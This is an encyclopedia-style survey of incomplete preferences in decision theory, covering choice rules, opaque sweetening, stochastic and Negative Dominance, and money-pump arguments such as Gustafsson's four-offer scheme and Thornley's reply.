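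Removing completeness from a standard set of axioms is not enough to derive this. When Nau does so, he obtains a set of functions in which the value of a prize can depend on the circumstances in which the agent receives it, as an umbrella is worth more in the rain. The usual axiom against such dependence then guarantees only that at least one function in the set corresponds to an ordinary pair. To represent the agent's preferences entirely with ordinary pairs, he has to strengthen that axiom.

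### Choosing when no option is best

An agent with gaps may face a set of options in which none is at least as good as all the others. One rule, maximality, permits her to choose any option unless she prefers another available option to it. From A, A+ and B, she may choose A+ or B, but not A.

In 1974 the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one function in the set. The two rules permit the same options among A, A+ and B, but can differ on compromises. Suppose the graduate's options are law at (10, 5), music at (5, 10), and a job managing an orchestra at (7, 7). She prefers neither law nor music to the orchestra job, because law is lower on v and music is lower on u, so maximality permits the orchestra job. E-admissibility forbids it, because law is best on u and music is best on v.

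The options E-admissibility permits can depend on which functions we include, even when her preferences stay the same. Suppose the orchestra job is slightly better, at (8, 8). It still isn't the best on u or v, but it scores 8 on their average, while law and music each score 7.5. Adding this average to the set changes none of her preferences, yet it makes the job permitted. We should therefore include all the weighted averages of u and v, so that the verdict doesn't depend on which of these equivalent sets we chose. The original job at (7, 7) is still forbidden, because either law or music scores at least 7.5 on every weighted average.

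Levi's rule is plausible because the graduate would never consider the job at (7, 7) the best, however she settled her values within this range, while maximality is plausible because she has no reason to reject a job when she prefers neither of the alternatives to it. Evren gives an example that favours Levi's rule, in which an academic must book a restaurant for a guest who may or may not want meat. One restaurant serves excellent vegetarian food, another serves excellent meat dishes, and a third does both badly. If the third is bad enough, a coin flip between the first two is better than the third whatever the guest likes. Similarly, a coin flip between law and music is worth 7.5 on both functions, so the graduate prefers it to an orchestra job at (7, 7). Evren proves that, for a wide class of preferences, the two rules agree once an agent can randomise among her options.

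This weakens the case for the orchestra job only if she is willing to choose her career by tossing a coin. After the toss, she has either law or music, and she doesn't prefer either to the job she gave up. The conflict between judging a gamble as a whole and judging its possible results leads to further paradoxes when these models are applied to risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a third, more permissive rule, which forbids an option only if its highest value is below the lowest value of some other option. This seems too weak. Ordinary law has values from 5 to 10, and better-paid law has values from 6 to 11. The ranges overlap, so the rule lets the graduate take the lower salary even though the higher one is better on both functions. That fact is lost if we know only the range for each option.

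Ties cause a subtler problem. Suppose a second law firm scores (10, 4), while the first scores (10, 5). On Dubra and colleagues' account, the graduate prefers the first firm. But Levi's rule permits her to choose the second, because it ties for best on u. To prevent this, Evren uses sets of functions on which she strictly prefers one option to another only if it scores higher on every function. As a result, she no longer prefers the first firm to the second, although it is better on v and no worse on u. Evren accepts this because he can then find the options she might choose by maximising one function at a time, at least when she can randomise.

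### Filling the gaps coherently

Jeffrey's weaker requirement is that an agent could fill the gaps in her preferences without violating any other requirement. A later, more exact version is that her preferences must be coherently extendible, which means that some complete ranking satisfies the other axioms and keeps each of her preferences as a preference and each of her indifferences as an indifference.

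If the complete ranking only has to be transitive, a simple test determines whether one can be found that fits the agent's preferences. Nishimura and Ok (2018), in *Preference Structures*, trace the test to the economist Kotaro Suzumura. The agent fails if she prefers Y to X even though a chain of options leads from X to Y, each of which she considers at least as good as the next. For example, she fails if she thinks A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as A+, but prefers A+ to A. An older theorem by Edward Szpilrajn implies that anyone with transitive preferences passes.

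Some transitive preferences cannot be extended to a complete ranking that also satisfies independence. Suppose the graduate has no preference between law and music. She prefers a coin flip between law and teaching to one between music and teaching, but she also prefers a coin flip between music and nursing to one between law and nursing. These preferences contain no cycle, so she could extend them to a complete, transitive ranking. But if that ranking satisfied independence, she would have to rank law above music because of her preference between the teaching gambles, and music above law because of her preference between the nursing gambles.

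Aumann's one-way function shows that this cannot happen to an agent who satisfies all the axioms except completeness. Ranking all lotteries by such a function preserves her preferences and indifferences and gives a complete ranking that satisfies expected utility. In the graduate's case, u + v is one such function and makes her indifferent between A and B. The function 2u + v ranks law first, by 25 to 20, and u + 2v ranks music first by the same margin. All three are coherent, and her present preferences don't favour any one of them.

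Extendibility is also a weaker requirement than Dubra and colleagues' axioms. Someone might prefer A+ to A and A to A−, but never have compared A+ with A−. Her preferences are not transitive, so they have no multi-utility representation. But she can easily fill the gap, just as someone with consistent beliefs can draw a conclusion she had overlooked. Every coherent extension ranks A+ above A−, whereas different extensions rank law and music differently. This difference suggests a way to distinguish gaps an agent should close as soon as she notices them from those her other preferences allow her to leave open.

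### What the models keep and give up

Multi-utility theory represents preferences with a set of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility functions, and expected utility theory is the special case in which one function is enough. As an account of rationality, it conflicts with the claim that a rational agent must have a single scale and choose whatever is highest on it. An economist can still accept the representation as a convenience without taking a view on that claim.

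The main drawback of using more than one utility function is that the model predicts less. Unless there is a tie, a single utility function predicts one choice from any finite set. With A, A+ and B on offer, the graduate's two functions predict only that she will not choose A. She may also choose B over A+ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday, which looks intransitive to someone who treats every choice as a preference. Whether these choices could leave her worse off is a question about choice over time.

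The larger the set of utility functions, the fewer choices the model rules out. If the set contained every possible utility function, the agent would have no preference between any two different lotteries, and every choice would fit the model. Allais's example also becomes harder to use as evidence against independence, because someone who can't rank the two lotteries in either of his pairs could choose the safe one in the first pair and the risky one in the second without violating the axiom. An analyst who wants to test the model therefore has to estimate the set from some choices and then use it to predict others.

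Nishimura and Ok try to recover some predictive power by using two relations. One contains the agent's sure preferences, which are transitive but may have gaps. The other contains her observed choices between pairs of options, which cover every pair but may form cycles. They require that if she is willing to choose X over Y, and surely prefers W to X, she is willing to choose W over Y. So if the graduate would ever choose ordinary law over music, she must also be willing to choose better-paid law over music. She would break this rule if she sometimes chose law at the lower salary but always chose music when law paid more.

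## How should an agent with incomplete preferences choose under risk?

Suppose the graduate must choose between two schemes, each of which assigns her a career by a fair coin toss. Let B+ be the musical career B with slightly higher pay. She prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but has a preferential gap between each legal career and each musical one.

| Scheme | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
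| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

The philosopher Caspar Hare introduced this kind of case, known as opaque sweetening, in 2010. Both schemes give her an even chance of law or music, and the sweetened scheme pays more whichever she gets. Yet if the coin lands heads, the sweetened scheme gives her B+ instead of A, and she doesn't prefer B+ to A. If it lands tails, she gets A+ instead of B, which she doesn't prefer either.

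The sweetened scheme ranks higher under a multi-utility representation. If her two utility functions assign (10, 5) to A, (5, 10) to B, (11, 6) to A+ and (6, 11) to B+, the sweetened scheme has an expected utility of 8.5 on both functions and the plain one has 7.5. But every such representation satisfies independence, so anyone who doubts that the sweetened scheme is better can also doubt the model.

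### Better chances without a better result

Stochastic dominance and statewise maximality conflict here, and Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue for stochastic dominance in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. Stochastic dominance requires an agent to prefer one gamble to another if, for every possible outcome, it gives her at least as great a chance of something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives her a greater chance. The sweetened scheme meets this condition. Under statewise maximality, she need not prefer one gamble to another if, in every state of the world, she need not prefer its outcome to the other's, so she need not prefer the sweetened scheme.

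Hare argues for the sweetened scheme by introducing a third scheme, which gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. The agent prefers the third scheme's result to the plain scheme's however the coin lands. The third scheme also offers the same chances of A+ and B+ as the sweetened scheme, and she has no reason to care which side of a fair coin brings which career. So she should also prefer the sweetened scheme to the plain one.

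On the other side, Hare considers the argument that the graduate may defer to a better-informed version of herself. If she knew how the coin had landed, she wouldn't prefer the sweetened scheme, so perhaps she needn't prefer it now. Francis and Gustafsson reply that deferring is not always sensible. Suppose one scheme gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. However the coin lands, her informed self would prefer one scheme to the other, but before the toss she should be indifferent. Or suppose she may bet on either side of the coin, winning $8 or losing $10. Her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but she should probably keep her money. A defender could restrict deference to permissions, so that she may choose whatever her informed self could permissibly choose in every state. Neither example refutes this restricted principle,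 but it is too close to statewise maximality to give us much independent reason to accept that view.

The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield argues that the purpose of decision theory is to help us get better outcomes, so a theory asks too much if it requires a choice that we know won't bring one. Francis and Gustafsson accept that outcomes are what matter, but point out that we need to decide how to treat states in which an agent has no preference between the results. If we treat those states as neutral and compare options using only the other states, we get cyclic preferences. Three gambles over equally likely states illustrate this.

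| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A+ | B | A |
| G₂ | A | A+ | B |
| G₃ | B | A | A+ |

G₁ gives her a better result than G₂ in the first state, and she has no preference between their results in the other two, so she would prefer G₁ to G₂. Likewise, she would prefer G₂ to G₃ because of the second state, and G₃ to G₁ because of the third.

Francis and Gustafsson suggest that any reason to favour a gamble should come from reasons to favour its possible outcomes. The two schemes in Hare's case offer equal artistic expression overall, since whatever one gains on heads it loses on tails, but the sweetened scheme offers more pay overall. An agent who cares about both artistic expression and pay therefore has a reason to prefer the sweetened scheme and none to prefer the plain one. On this view, caring about outcomes supports stochastic dominance.

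An opponent may still ask why she should be indifferent to swapping A and B between heads and tails when she can't compare them. Francis and Gustafsson derive this from simpler cases. Let C be a career worse than both A and B in every respect she cares about. They assume that she is indifferent to swapping two outcomes between equally likely states if one is at least as good as the other in every respect, which is true of A and C and of B and C. They also assume transitivity and Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets her ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome.

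| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A | B | C |
| H₂ | C | B | A |
| H₃ | B | C | A |
| H₄ | B | A | C |

Exchanging A and C turns H₁ into H₂, exchanging B and C turns H₂ into H₃, and exchanging A and C again turns H₃ into H₄. She is indifferent at every step, so by transitivity she is indifferent between H₁ and H₄. Both give C in state 3. If she ignores that state, they differ only in which of two equally likely states gives A and which gives B, so she must also be indifferent to exchanging A and B between those states. It doesn't follow that she can compare A with B.

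To keep statewise maximality, one must reject one of these assumptions, and the one about C seems the most likely candidate. But the principle also causes problems for gambles that have little to do with incomparability. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines a risk-neutral collector called Mira, who values each extra marble as much as the last and values matchsticks in the same way. She has a gap between her present collection and one with two fewer marbles and four more matchsticks. We offer her two games. In one, she loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, an average gain of zero. In the other, she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails, an average gain of one marble. She should surely prefer the marble game. But she need not prefer losing two marbles to losing four matchsticks, or winning four marbles to winning four matchsticks, so statewise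 maximality permits her not to prefer the marble game.

Hare also developed a theory he called deferentialism, which fits statewise maximality, but he eventually rejected it. It lets an agent use a different utility function in each state. Lederman shows that Mira could then refuse a coin toss in which she wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails. She would only need to use a function that gives matchsticks almost no weight if the coin lands heads, and another that gives them a great deal of weight if it lands tails.

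Stochastic dominance also has some odd consequences. In *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance*, Ryan Doody (2019) thinks philosophers have been too quick to dismiss Prospectism, Hare's name for the view that we should choose the option with the best prospects. But he argues that it has a worse problem, which is that it can require an agent to take a gamble that is not better than the alternative in any state and is probably worse. Suppose the graduate has a preference gap between music and law at any salary from $101,000 to $104,500, and that five states are equally likely.

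| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Law, $104,000 | Law, $103,000 | Law, $102,000 | Law, $101,000 | B |
| Second | Law, $103,500 | Law, $102,500 | Law, $101,500 | B+ | Law, $104,500 |

The second gamble is worse in the first three states, and she has no preference between the two gambles' outcomes in the last two. But it stochastically dominates the first, because we can match each of its five outcomes with a slightly worse outcome of the first gamble. If her preferences were complete, some particular state would have to make up for the losses, but here states 4 and 5 do so together. The second gamble moves music from one of these states to the other and raises the pay for law from $101,000 to $104,500. That $3,500 raise is more than the $1,500 she loses across the first three states. She might object that she can't be better off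 in two states at once, but she chooses between the gambles before she knows which state she is in.

### Negative Dominance

Rejecting statewise maximality doesn't remove every conflict of this kind. Suppose we score careers by how much security and artistic expression they add to a fallback job. Law scores (3, 0), music scores (0, 3), and managing an orchestra scores (1, 1). If these scores are an agent's two utility functions, a coin toss between law and music has an expected score of 1.5 on both, which is higher than the orchestra job's 1. The multi-utility model therefore implies that she prefers the coin toss. Yet she prefers neither law nor music to the orchestra job, because each scores lower on one function.

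This violates Lederman's principle of Negative Dominance. If an agent prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second, even if those outcomes occur in different states. The principle is weaker than statewise maximality, and Hare's case doesn't violate it, because the graduate prefers A+ to A even though they come up on different sides of the coin. An agent with complete preferences who violated it would prefer a gamble whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of the alternative.

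Lederman's main argument for the principle is that preferences between gambles need an explanation. If an agent has no taste for gambling as such, it is hard to see why she would prefer a gamble to an alternative when she doesn't prefer anything she could win to that alternative. Suppose she may choose any of the three careers when all are on offer, and we then replace law and music with a coin toss between them. It would be strange if she now had to give up the orchestra job, which she was free to take before. Levi's rule avoids this by forbidding the orchestra job in the three-way choice as well, but Lederman finds it implausible to forbid an option she could permissibly choose over either rival alone.

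The principle nevertheless conflicts with independence. Lederman (2023), *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proves this. Applied to the three careers, the proof assumes that she values each point of security equally when artistic expression is fixed, and vice versa, and that she is neutral about risk.

1. An even gamble on (3, 1) or (−1, 1) varies only in security and has an average of (1, 1). She is therefore indifferent between it and the orchestra job. The same is true of an even gamble on (1, 3) or (1, −1), which varies only in artistic expression.
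2. By independence, she is also indifferent between the orchestra job and an even mixture of these two gambles. The mixture gives her a one-in-four chance of each of (3, 1), (−1, 1), (1, 3) and (1, −1).
3. We now improve two of its outcomes, replacing (−1, 1) with (−1, 3) and (1, −1) with (3, −1). She must prefer the improved mixture to the orchestra job.
4. The improved mixture consists of an even gamble on (−1, 3) or (1, 3), which she values at (0, 3), and an even gamble on (3, 1) or (3, −1), which she values at (3, 0). By independence, she is indifferent between the mixture and an even gamble on (0, 3) or (3, 0).
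5. So she prefers a coin toss between law and music to the orchestra job, although she prefers neither career to it.

Independence, together with how she values gambles in which only one thing varies, implies that she values the coin toss at its average, so we don't have to assume it.

The conflict remains even if she accepts some trade-offs, such as giving up a point of security for eleven points of artistic expression, or the reverse, as long as she still has a gap between (1, 1) and each of (3, 0) and (0, 3). She also needn't be neutral about risk, since Lederman proves a similar result for someone to whom each extra point matters less than the last. It is enough that every gamble that varies in only one respect is exactly as good as some sure outcome between its best and worst, and that every intermediate outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between a better outcome and a worse one.

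### What each way out costs

If the graduate gives up Negative Dominance, she can keep independence and the multi-utility model. But she must then sometimes prefer one gamble to another for a reason that isn't reflected in any preference between their prizes. Lederman calls this a fetish for "global features" of gambles and wants to know why rationality should require it.

Francis and Gustafsson make the opposite charge, that Negative Dominance requires a fetish for overall rankings. In their example, someone can take a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, or toss a coin between a job with $100,000 and 55 days and one with $200,000 and 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days, less of both than the sure job, so a person who values money and vacation linearly would presumably prefer the sure job. She may do so even if she wouldn't prefer it to either of the other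 packages. This example will not persuade someone who doubts that averages are a good guide when money and vacation vary together. But it does supply some of the explanation Lederman wants, because each thing she cares about counts in favour of the sure job.

If "better" is vague, there is a further explanation. Suppose every way of making it precise gives security some weight k between 0 and 1, and gives artistic expression the remaining 1 − k. The coin toss is then worth 1.5 and the orchestra job 1 whatever k is, so the toss is definitely better. Law is better than the orchestra job if k is above 1/3, and music is better if k is below 2/3. So on every precise meaning, at least one of law and music is better than the orchestra job, though it may be indeterminate which. As Lederman notes, followers of Raz can't use this explanation, because they think the careers are incomparable however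 precisely we speak.

Alternatively, she could keep Negative Dominance and give up independence. Lederman develops a theory that does this. It requires her to be indifferent between a gamble and its average if she can rank every pair of the gamble's possible outcomes. For example, a coin toss between (3, 3) and (0, 0) is exactly as good as (1.5, 1.5), so she prefers the toss to the orchestra job. A coin toss between (3, 0) and (0, 3) has the same average, but she can't rank its outcomes, so the rule doesn't apply and she may keep the orchestra job. The average doesn't reflect that she can get a lot of security only by giving up artistic expression. Lederman proves that this rule is consistent with both Negative Dominance and stochastic dominance, so the theory still recommends the sweetened scheme in Hare's case.

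Stochastic dominance needs a more careful definition in this theory. Suppose one gamble gives a 70% chance of (2, 2) and a 30% chance of (0, 0), while another gives a one-third chance each of (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). For each of these outcomes, the first gamble is at least as likely as the second to yield that outcome or something better, so it dominates on the usual definition. But it also has a 30% chance of (0, 0), which is worse than anything the second could yield. Following Jeffrey Sanford Russell, Lederman requires that we can divide the two gambles into matching portions of probability so that the dominating gamble is at least as good in every portion and better in some.

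Independence fails in surprising places in this theory. In the version Lederman uses to prove consistency, steps 2 and 4 of the argument both fail. The agent can be indifferent between each half of a gamble and some sure outcome, but not between the whole gamble and the corresponding mixture of those outcomes. Allais's example does not help justify these failures, because people who defend his choices appeal to risk aversion, while the graduate here may be risk-neutral. Lederman has found no utility formula for the theory and no single idea that would explain its axioms, and is not convinced that the theory is correct.

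She can keep both principles if she makes her preferences much less complete. Lederman shows that Negative Dominance is compatible with a multi-utility representation that includes every function on which more security and more artistic expression are never worse. One such function assigns 1 to any career at least as good as (1, 1) in both respects and 0 to all others, so the orchestra job has a higher expected utility than the coin toss. But the set also includes functions representing every possible attitude to risk. She would therefore have no preference between taking and refusing a coin toss that would either gain her a hundred points of security or lose her one, even with nothing else at stake. This seems a serious drawback for someone whose only difficulty was comparing security with artistic expression.

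### The argument from two people

In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) use Negative Dominance to argue against incomparability itself. Their argument is about which outcomes are better, whereas the earlier puzzle was about what an agent prefers. It doesn't use independence, so Lederman's alternative theory doesn't answer it.

They replace independence with a principle about what is good for people, which they call Personal Good. Suppose everyone has the same chance of existing under two lotteries. If the first gives each person prospects at least as good as the second does, and gives someone better prospects, then the first is better overall. A person's prospects under one lottery count as better only if they stochastically dominate that person's prospects under the other, so the principle doesn't settle how much risk people should accept.

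An earlier version of the paper, *Share the Sugar* (2024), gives the full proof. Suppose Ann and Bea each have either a life in law (A) or a life in music (B), and that these lives are incomparable.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First | Ann A, Bea B | Ann B, Bea A |
| Second | Ann A+, Bea A | Ann B, Bea B |

1. If two outcomes differ only in that one person has life A in one and life B in the other, they are incomparable overall. So an outcome in which both women have B is incomparable with either outcome of the first lottery, and so is one in which both have A.
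2. A small enough improvement to one life doesn't remove this incomparability. So the outcome in which Ann has A+ and Bea has A is also incomparable with either outcome of the first lottery.
3. No outcome of the second lottery is therefore better than any outcome of the first. By Negative Dominance, the second lottery is not better.
4. But the second lottery gives Ann an even chance of A+ or B instead of A or B, and gives Bea the same chances as before. By Personal Good, it is better.

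One might object to step 2 that giving Ann A+ and Bea A is better than giving Ann A and Bea B, since it is better for Ann and not worse for Bea. But if an outcome were better whenever it was better for someone and worse for nobody, we would get a cycle, as we can see by reading the three states in the table of G₁, G₂ and G₃ as three people.

The same proof covers several other kinds of incomparability. If B stands for never existing, the proof counts against the view that adding a person with a certain sort of life makes the world neither better nor worse nor equally good. Personal Good still applies because everyone has an even chance of existing under both lotteries. If we replace Ann and Bea with two groups, the proof also counts against incomparability between, say, a higher total of welfare and a more equal distribution. This last argument assumes that exchanging one distribution for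 the other within a group makes outcomes incomparable whatever happens to everyone else, so it might not cover incomparability that depends on how the whole population is arranged.

Tarsney and colleagues argue that if all outcomes are comparable, so are all lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. They assume stochastic dominance, transitivity, Personal Good, and that for any outcome, any sufficiently large group of possible people could make up the population of an equally good one. We can then replace the outcomes of a lottery with equally good ones so that nobody exists in more than one state. If the states are equally likely, moving all these people into one state leaves the others empty without changing anyone's prospects. Two lotteries rearranged this way differ in only one state, so we can compare them by comparing their outcomes in that state.

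Someone who believes in incomparable lives could reject Personal Good, as some egalitarians already do. Suppose one coin toss gives Ann and Bea each a welfare of 1 on heads and 0 on tails. Another gives Ann 1.01 and Bea 0 on heads, and the reverse on tails. The second toss improves each woman's prospects but guarantees inequality. This reason to doubt Personal Good has nothing to do with incomparability, and Tarsney and colleagues observe that the argument can be adjusted so that the lottery favoured by Personal Good is no less equal.

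They think it more natural to reject Negative Dominance. A person who cares fundamentally about how each individual fares can treat overall value as a summary that is useful for comparing outcomes but may omit something that matters under risk. Such a person could adopt a weaker principle, on which one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the rankings of lives and outcomes, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The second lottery meets this condition. If A is at least as good as B, then A+ for Ann and A for Bea is better than A for Ann and B for Bea. If B is better than A, then B for both is better than A for Ann and B for Bea. The drawback is that they must also reject statewise maximality, since it is stronger than Negative Dominance, and several philosophers have built their accounts of incomplete preference around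 it.

### Do these results require completeness?

With complete preferences, all the principles in Lederman's puzzle are compatible, so the puzzle is some evidence for completeness. The argument about Ann and Bea likewise supports a complete ranking of outcomes, but its two main principles, Negative Dominance and Personal Good, sometimes conflict even when all outcomes are comparable. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery that might create one person, or three, or seven, and so on without limit, with probabilities of 1/3, 2/9, 4/27 and so on. Each person in the last group added has a welfare of −1, and everyone else has 1. The last group always outnumbers the rest by one, so total welfare is certain to be −1. Yet each person, if she exists, has a 2/3 chance of a good life. A second lottery reverses all the signs, so the total is certain to be 1 and each person's chance of a good life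 is only 1/3. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better, but if we rank outcomes by total welfare, Negative Dominance implies that it isn't. Someone who believes in incomparability can therefore reply that one of these principles was already doubtful, though it might still hold when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

Lederman also doubts that we can learn much about outcomes from facts about gambles. We can easily say which of two bundles of dollar bills is worth more, and having trouble comparing two casino bets doesn't make us doubt that judgment. Likewise, if two lives are incomparable, gambles on them may be awkward to rank, but this doesn't give us a reason to think that one life must be better or that they are equally good. This reply is less effective against someone who thinks that we learn how good outcomes are partly by considering what risks are worth taking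 for them, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method.

If outcomes can be incomparable, it seems hard to justify requiring complete preferences. Suppose the graduate knows that neither law nor the orchestra job is better and that they aren't equally good, and nothing else is at stake. Lederman asks what we could say to persuade her to form a preference. We could tell her that a preference would let her satisfy both independence and Negative Dominance, but this wouldn't tell her which one to form. If she gave security a weight of 0.3, law would be worth 0.9 and she would prefer the orchestra job, which is worth 1. At a weight of 0.4, law would be worth 1.2 and she would prefer it. Both weights satisfy every principle in the puzzle, and she would still have to pick one without a reason to think it correct.

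## Do incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses?

The graduate would have a reason to settle on some weight, even an arbitrary one, if her gap led to losses. Defenders of completeness try to show that it does with a money pump. Such arguments usually concern someone with cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines a scholar who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean gives him the full professorship and then charges him $20 for each swap he wants. After three swaps he has his original contract back and is $60 poorer.

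People draw three conclusions from stories like this: that a trader could exploit the agent, that the agent's preferences are irrational, and, most boldly, that the agent will change until it maximises expected utility. None of these follows directly from the others. A trader with inside information can exploit a perfectly rational person, and someone with irrational preferences may keep them for life if nobody offers her the wrong trades.

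### Law for music and back again

Suppose the graduate has an offer of the legal job (A). A broker tells her in advance that he will offer to swap it for the musical job (B) and, if she accepts, will then offer to swap that for the legal job at slightly lower pay (A−). She has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, so she may accept both swaps. She would then end up with A−, although she could have kept A by doing nothing.

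Her preferences allow this loss but don't force it on her, since she may also refuse either swap. The broker therefore can't rely on the scheme. If she stops at B, he has only exchanged one job for another. The example shows that someone with a preferential gap might lose out through carelessness, but not that the gap is irrational.

Gustafsson argues that the first of the two swaps is the mistake. He assumes that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free, so something is wrong with making both swaps. If her preferences are rational, one of the two choices must be irrational. It can't be the second, because by then A is gone and she is choosing between two jobs she doesn't rank, so it must be the first. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what she will actually do later, and concludes that swapping A for B is irrational even if she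 would go on to keep B. He calls this rule a requirement of precaution. In this case it rules out giving up A for a choice between B and A−.

Precaution saves her from the broker's simple scheme. But Gustafsson found another scheme that works only against people who follow it.

### Four offers

The legal job A pays $80,000, and A− and A−− are the same job at $79,000 and $78,000. The musical job B pays $50,000, and B− is the same job at $49,000. The graduate ranks jobs of each type by pay, but has a gap between any legal job and any musical one. She starts with A, and the broker announces that he will make up to four offers.

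| Offer | If she accepts | If she declines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− | offer 3 |
| 3 | B | offer 4 |
| 4 | B− | keeps A |

She can keep A by declining every time. To see what she will do instead, we work backwards.

1. At offer 4 she has no preference between B− and A, so she might choose either.
2. At offer 3, declining might therefore bring her B−, which is worse than B, and can't bring her anything she prefers to B. Precaution tells her to accept B.
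3. At offer 2, she can take A−− or decline and get B. She has no preference, so she might do either.
4. At offer 1, declining might therefore bring her A−−, which is worse than A−, and can't bring her anything she prefers to A−. Precaution tells her to accept A−.

She takes the first offer and gives up $1,000 a year for nothing. This time her principles require her to accept, so the broker can count on it and never has to give up the musical job. If the gaps in her preferences persist despite small changes in pay, he can add earlier rounds of the same scheme, each slightly raising the amount she will pay to avoid the next, until she hands over a large sum at the start.

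The argument needs several assumptions, which come to roughly these:

- The graduate's gap survives a small loss on either side. If it survives a small cut in legal pay, it also survives some small cut in musical pay.
- She knows all the offers beforehand, predicts her later choices and takes them into account. She trusts herself to choose rationally as long as she hasn't yet chosen irrationally.
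- Only the options still open to her affect which choice is rational. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- Knowingly paying for what one could keep for free is irrational.
- If a series of choices is irrational, then one of the choices is, unless the agent's beliefs or preferences were irrational already.
- What she will in fact do later makes no difference to whether her present choice is rational, although her predictions about it may.
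- Such a series of offers is possible, and preferences that would force her to act irrationally in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

Gustafsson doesn't need to claim that anyone will meet such a broker, because he thinks a person's rationality shouldn't depend on which offers she happens to get. His conclusion is therefore about rationality, and gives us no reason to expect people with gaps in their preferences to lose money or change those preferences.

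He also doesn't think people must have an opinion about every pair of options. On his account, someone prefers X to Y if they are disposed to rank X higher when they compare the two, much as a calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. The electrician who has never considered whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut may therefore have complete preferences, but the graduate doesn't, because she has compared law with music and still has no ranking.

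### Remembering what one turned down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in 2023 that an agent can avoid these losses by never choosing an option she considers worse than one she has already turned down. His interest in preference gaps comes from a proposal for AI systems that accept being shut down.

In the two-swap scheme, the graduate turns down A when she accepts B. She prefers A to A−, so under the policy she refuses A− and keeps B. She loses nothing by her own standards in refusing, since she doesn't prefer A− to B. She ends up with B, which she doesn't consider worse than A, the job she began with.

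The policy also protects her from a loss in the four-offer case. If she declines A− at the start, she will also decline A−−, because it is worse than the A− she turned down. At offer 3 she may accept B. If she declines it, she can't take B− at offer 4, because B− is worse than B, so she keeps A. Declining the first offer therefore leads to A or B. She prefers A to A− and doesn't consider B worse than A−, so declining no longer carries the risk that made precaution recommend accepting.

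If her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she thinks ahead, the policy never makes her act against a preference and only settles choices where she has none. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy rules out Y because she prefers X to Y, but she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity she also prefers X to Z, so both options are worse than X, and she would not have turned down X if she had foreseen this choice. If she doesn't know the offers, she may lose out, but then we can blame her ignorance instead of her preferences.

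Thornley's reply is very strong against the claim that incomplete preferences make an agent exploitable. It is less conclusive against Gustafsson, who considers a similar policy and objects to it.

### Should past options matter?

Suppose two graduates must each choose between jobs B and A−. They have the same preferences, but one has never had any other offer, while the other turned down A last week. The first may choose either job. If the second may not choose A−, the reason must be that she turned down A, which she can no longer change.

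Gustafsson thinks this treats a sunk cost as a reason. He grants that his argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to stick to their plans whenever they had no preference for departing from them. But he can't see what would be irrational about departing. At offer 4, for example, the graduate had presumably ruled out B− only because she could get B instead, and that reason no longer applies once B is gone.

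She could answer that she needs some way to choose between jobs she doesn't rank, and that remembering what she turned down is at least as sensible as tossing a coin. That seems right, and the policy is enough to keep her from losing money. But Gustafsson asks what rationality permits, not what a prudent person would do, so she hasn't answered him yet. If the policy is only a good habit, choosing A− over B is still permissible, and his argument can continue. To block it, she must say that choosing A− would be irrational for someone who had turned down A, or reject another of his assumptions.

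But suppose the graduate is certain that she will keep B if she swaps A for it, because she always follows Thornley's policy. She would be exchanging one job for another that she doesn't consider worse, with no danger of ending up with A−. Gustafsson must still say that the swap is irrational, which is awkward for his view. He accepts that this may seem puzzling, and attributes that to the thought that abandoning the policy later would be irrational, a thought that separability rules out. Someone who finds the swap harmless might instead take this as a reason to doubt separability.

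### The holiday puzzle

An agent can't always guard against a loss at the first step, as an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden shows. Seamus Bradley calls it the holiday puzzle in *Pick the sugar*. One box contains tickets for a safari and another contains tickets for a scuba-diving trip. You don't prefer either holiday to the other, and adding $50 to one of them wouldn't change that. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you choose a box to take.

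Suppose you put the $50 in the safari box on Monday. On Tuesday you choose between a safari with $50 and a scuba trip without it, and you have no preference. If you take the scuba trip, you miss out on $50 you could have had by putting the money in the scuba box. Putting it in the scuba box creates the same risk if you then choose the safari. Gustafsson also describes a money pump of this kind, but he doesn't base his argument on it, because a trader who used it might merely exchange one good for another.

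Bradley finds three claims attractive that can't all be true:

- Preferences can be incomplete.
- It is permissible to choose an option if you prefer no other available option to it.
- It is impermissible to take the box without the money on Tuesday.

Hedden seems to reject the last claim. He holds that what is rational for you to do depends only on your present state of mind, so if you have no preference on Tuesday, you may take either box. The philosopher Adam Elga rejects the first. Bradley gives up the second, which is half of the maximality rule for choosing without a complete ranking. He keeps the other half, that you may not choose an option if you prefer an available alternative, but thinks your preferences don't determine whether an option is permissible when you prefer no available alternative to it.

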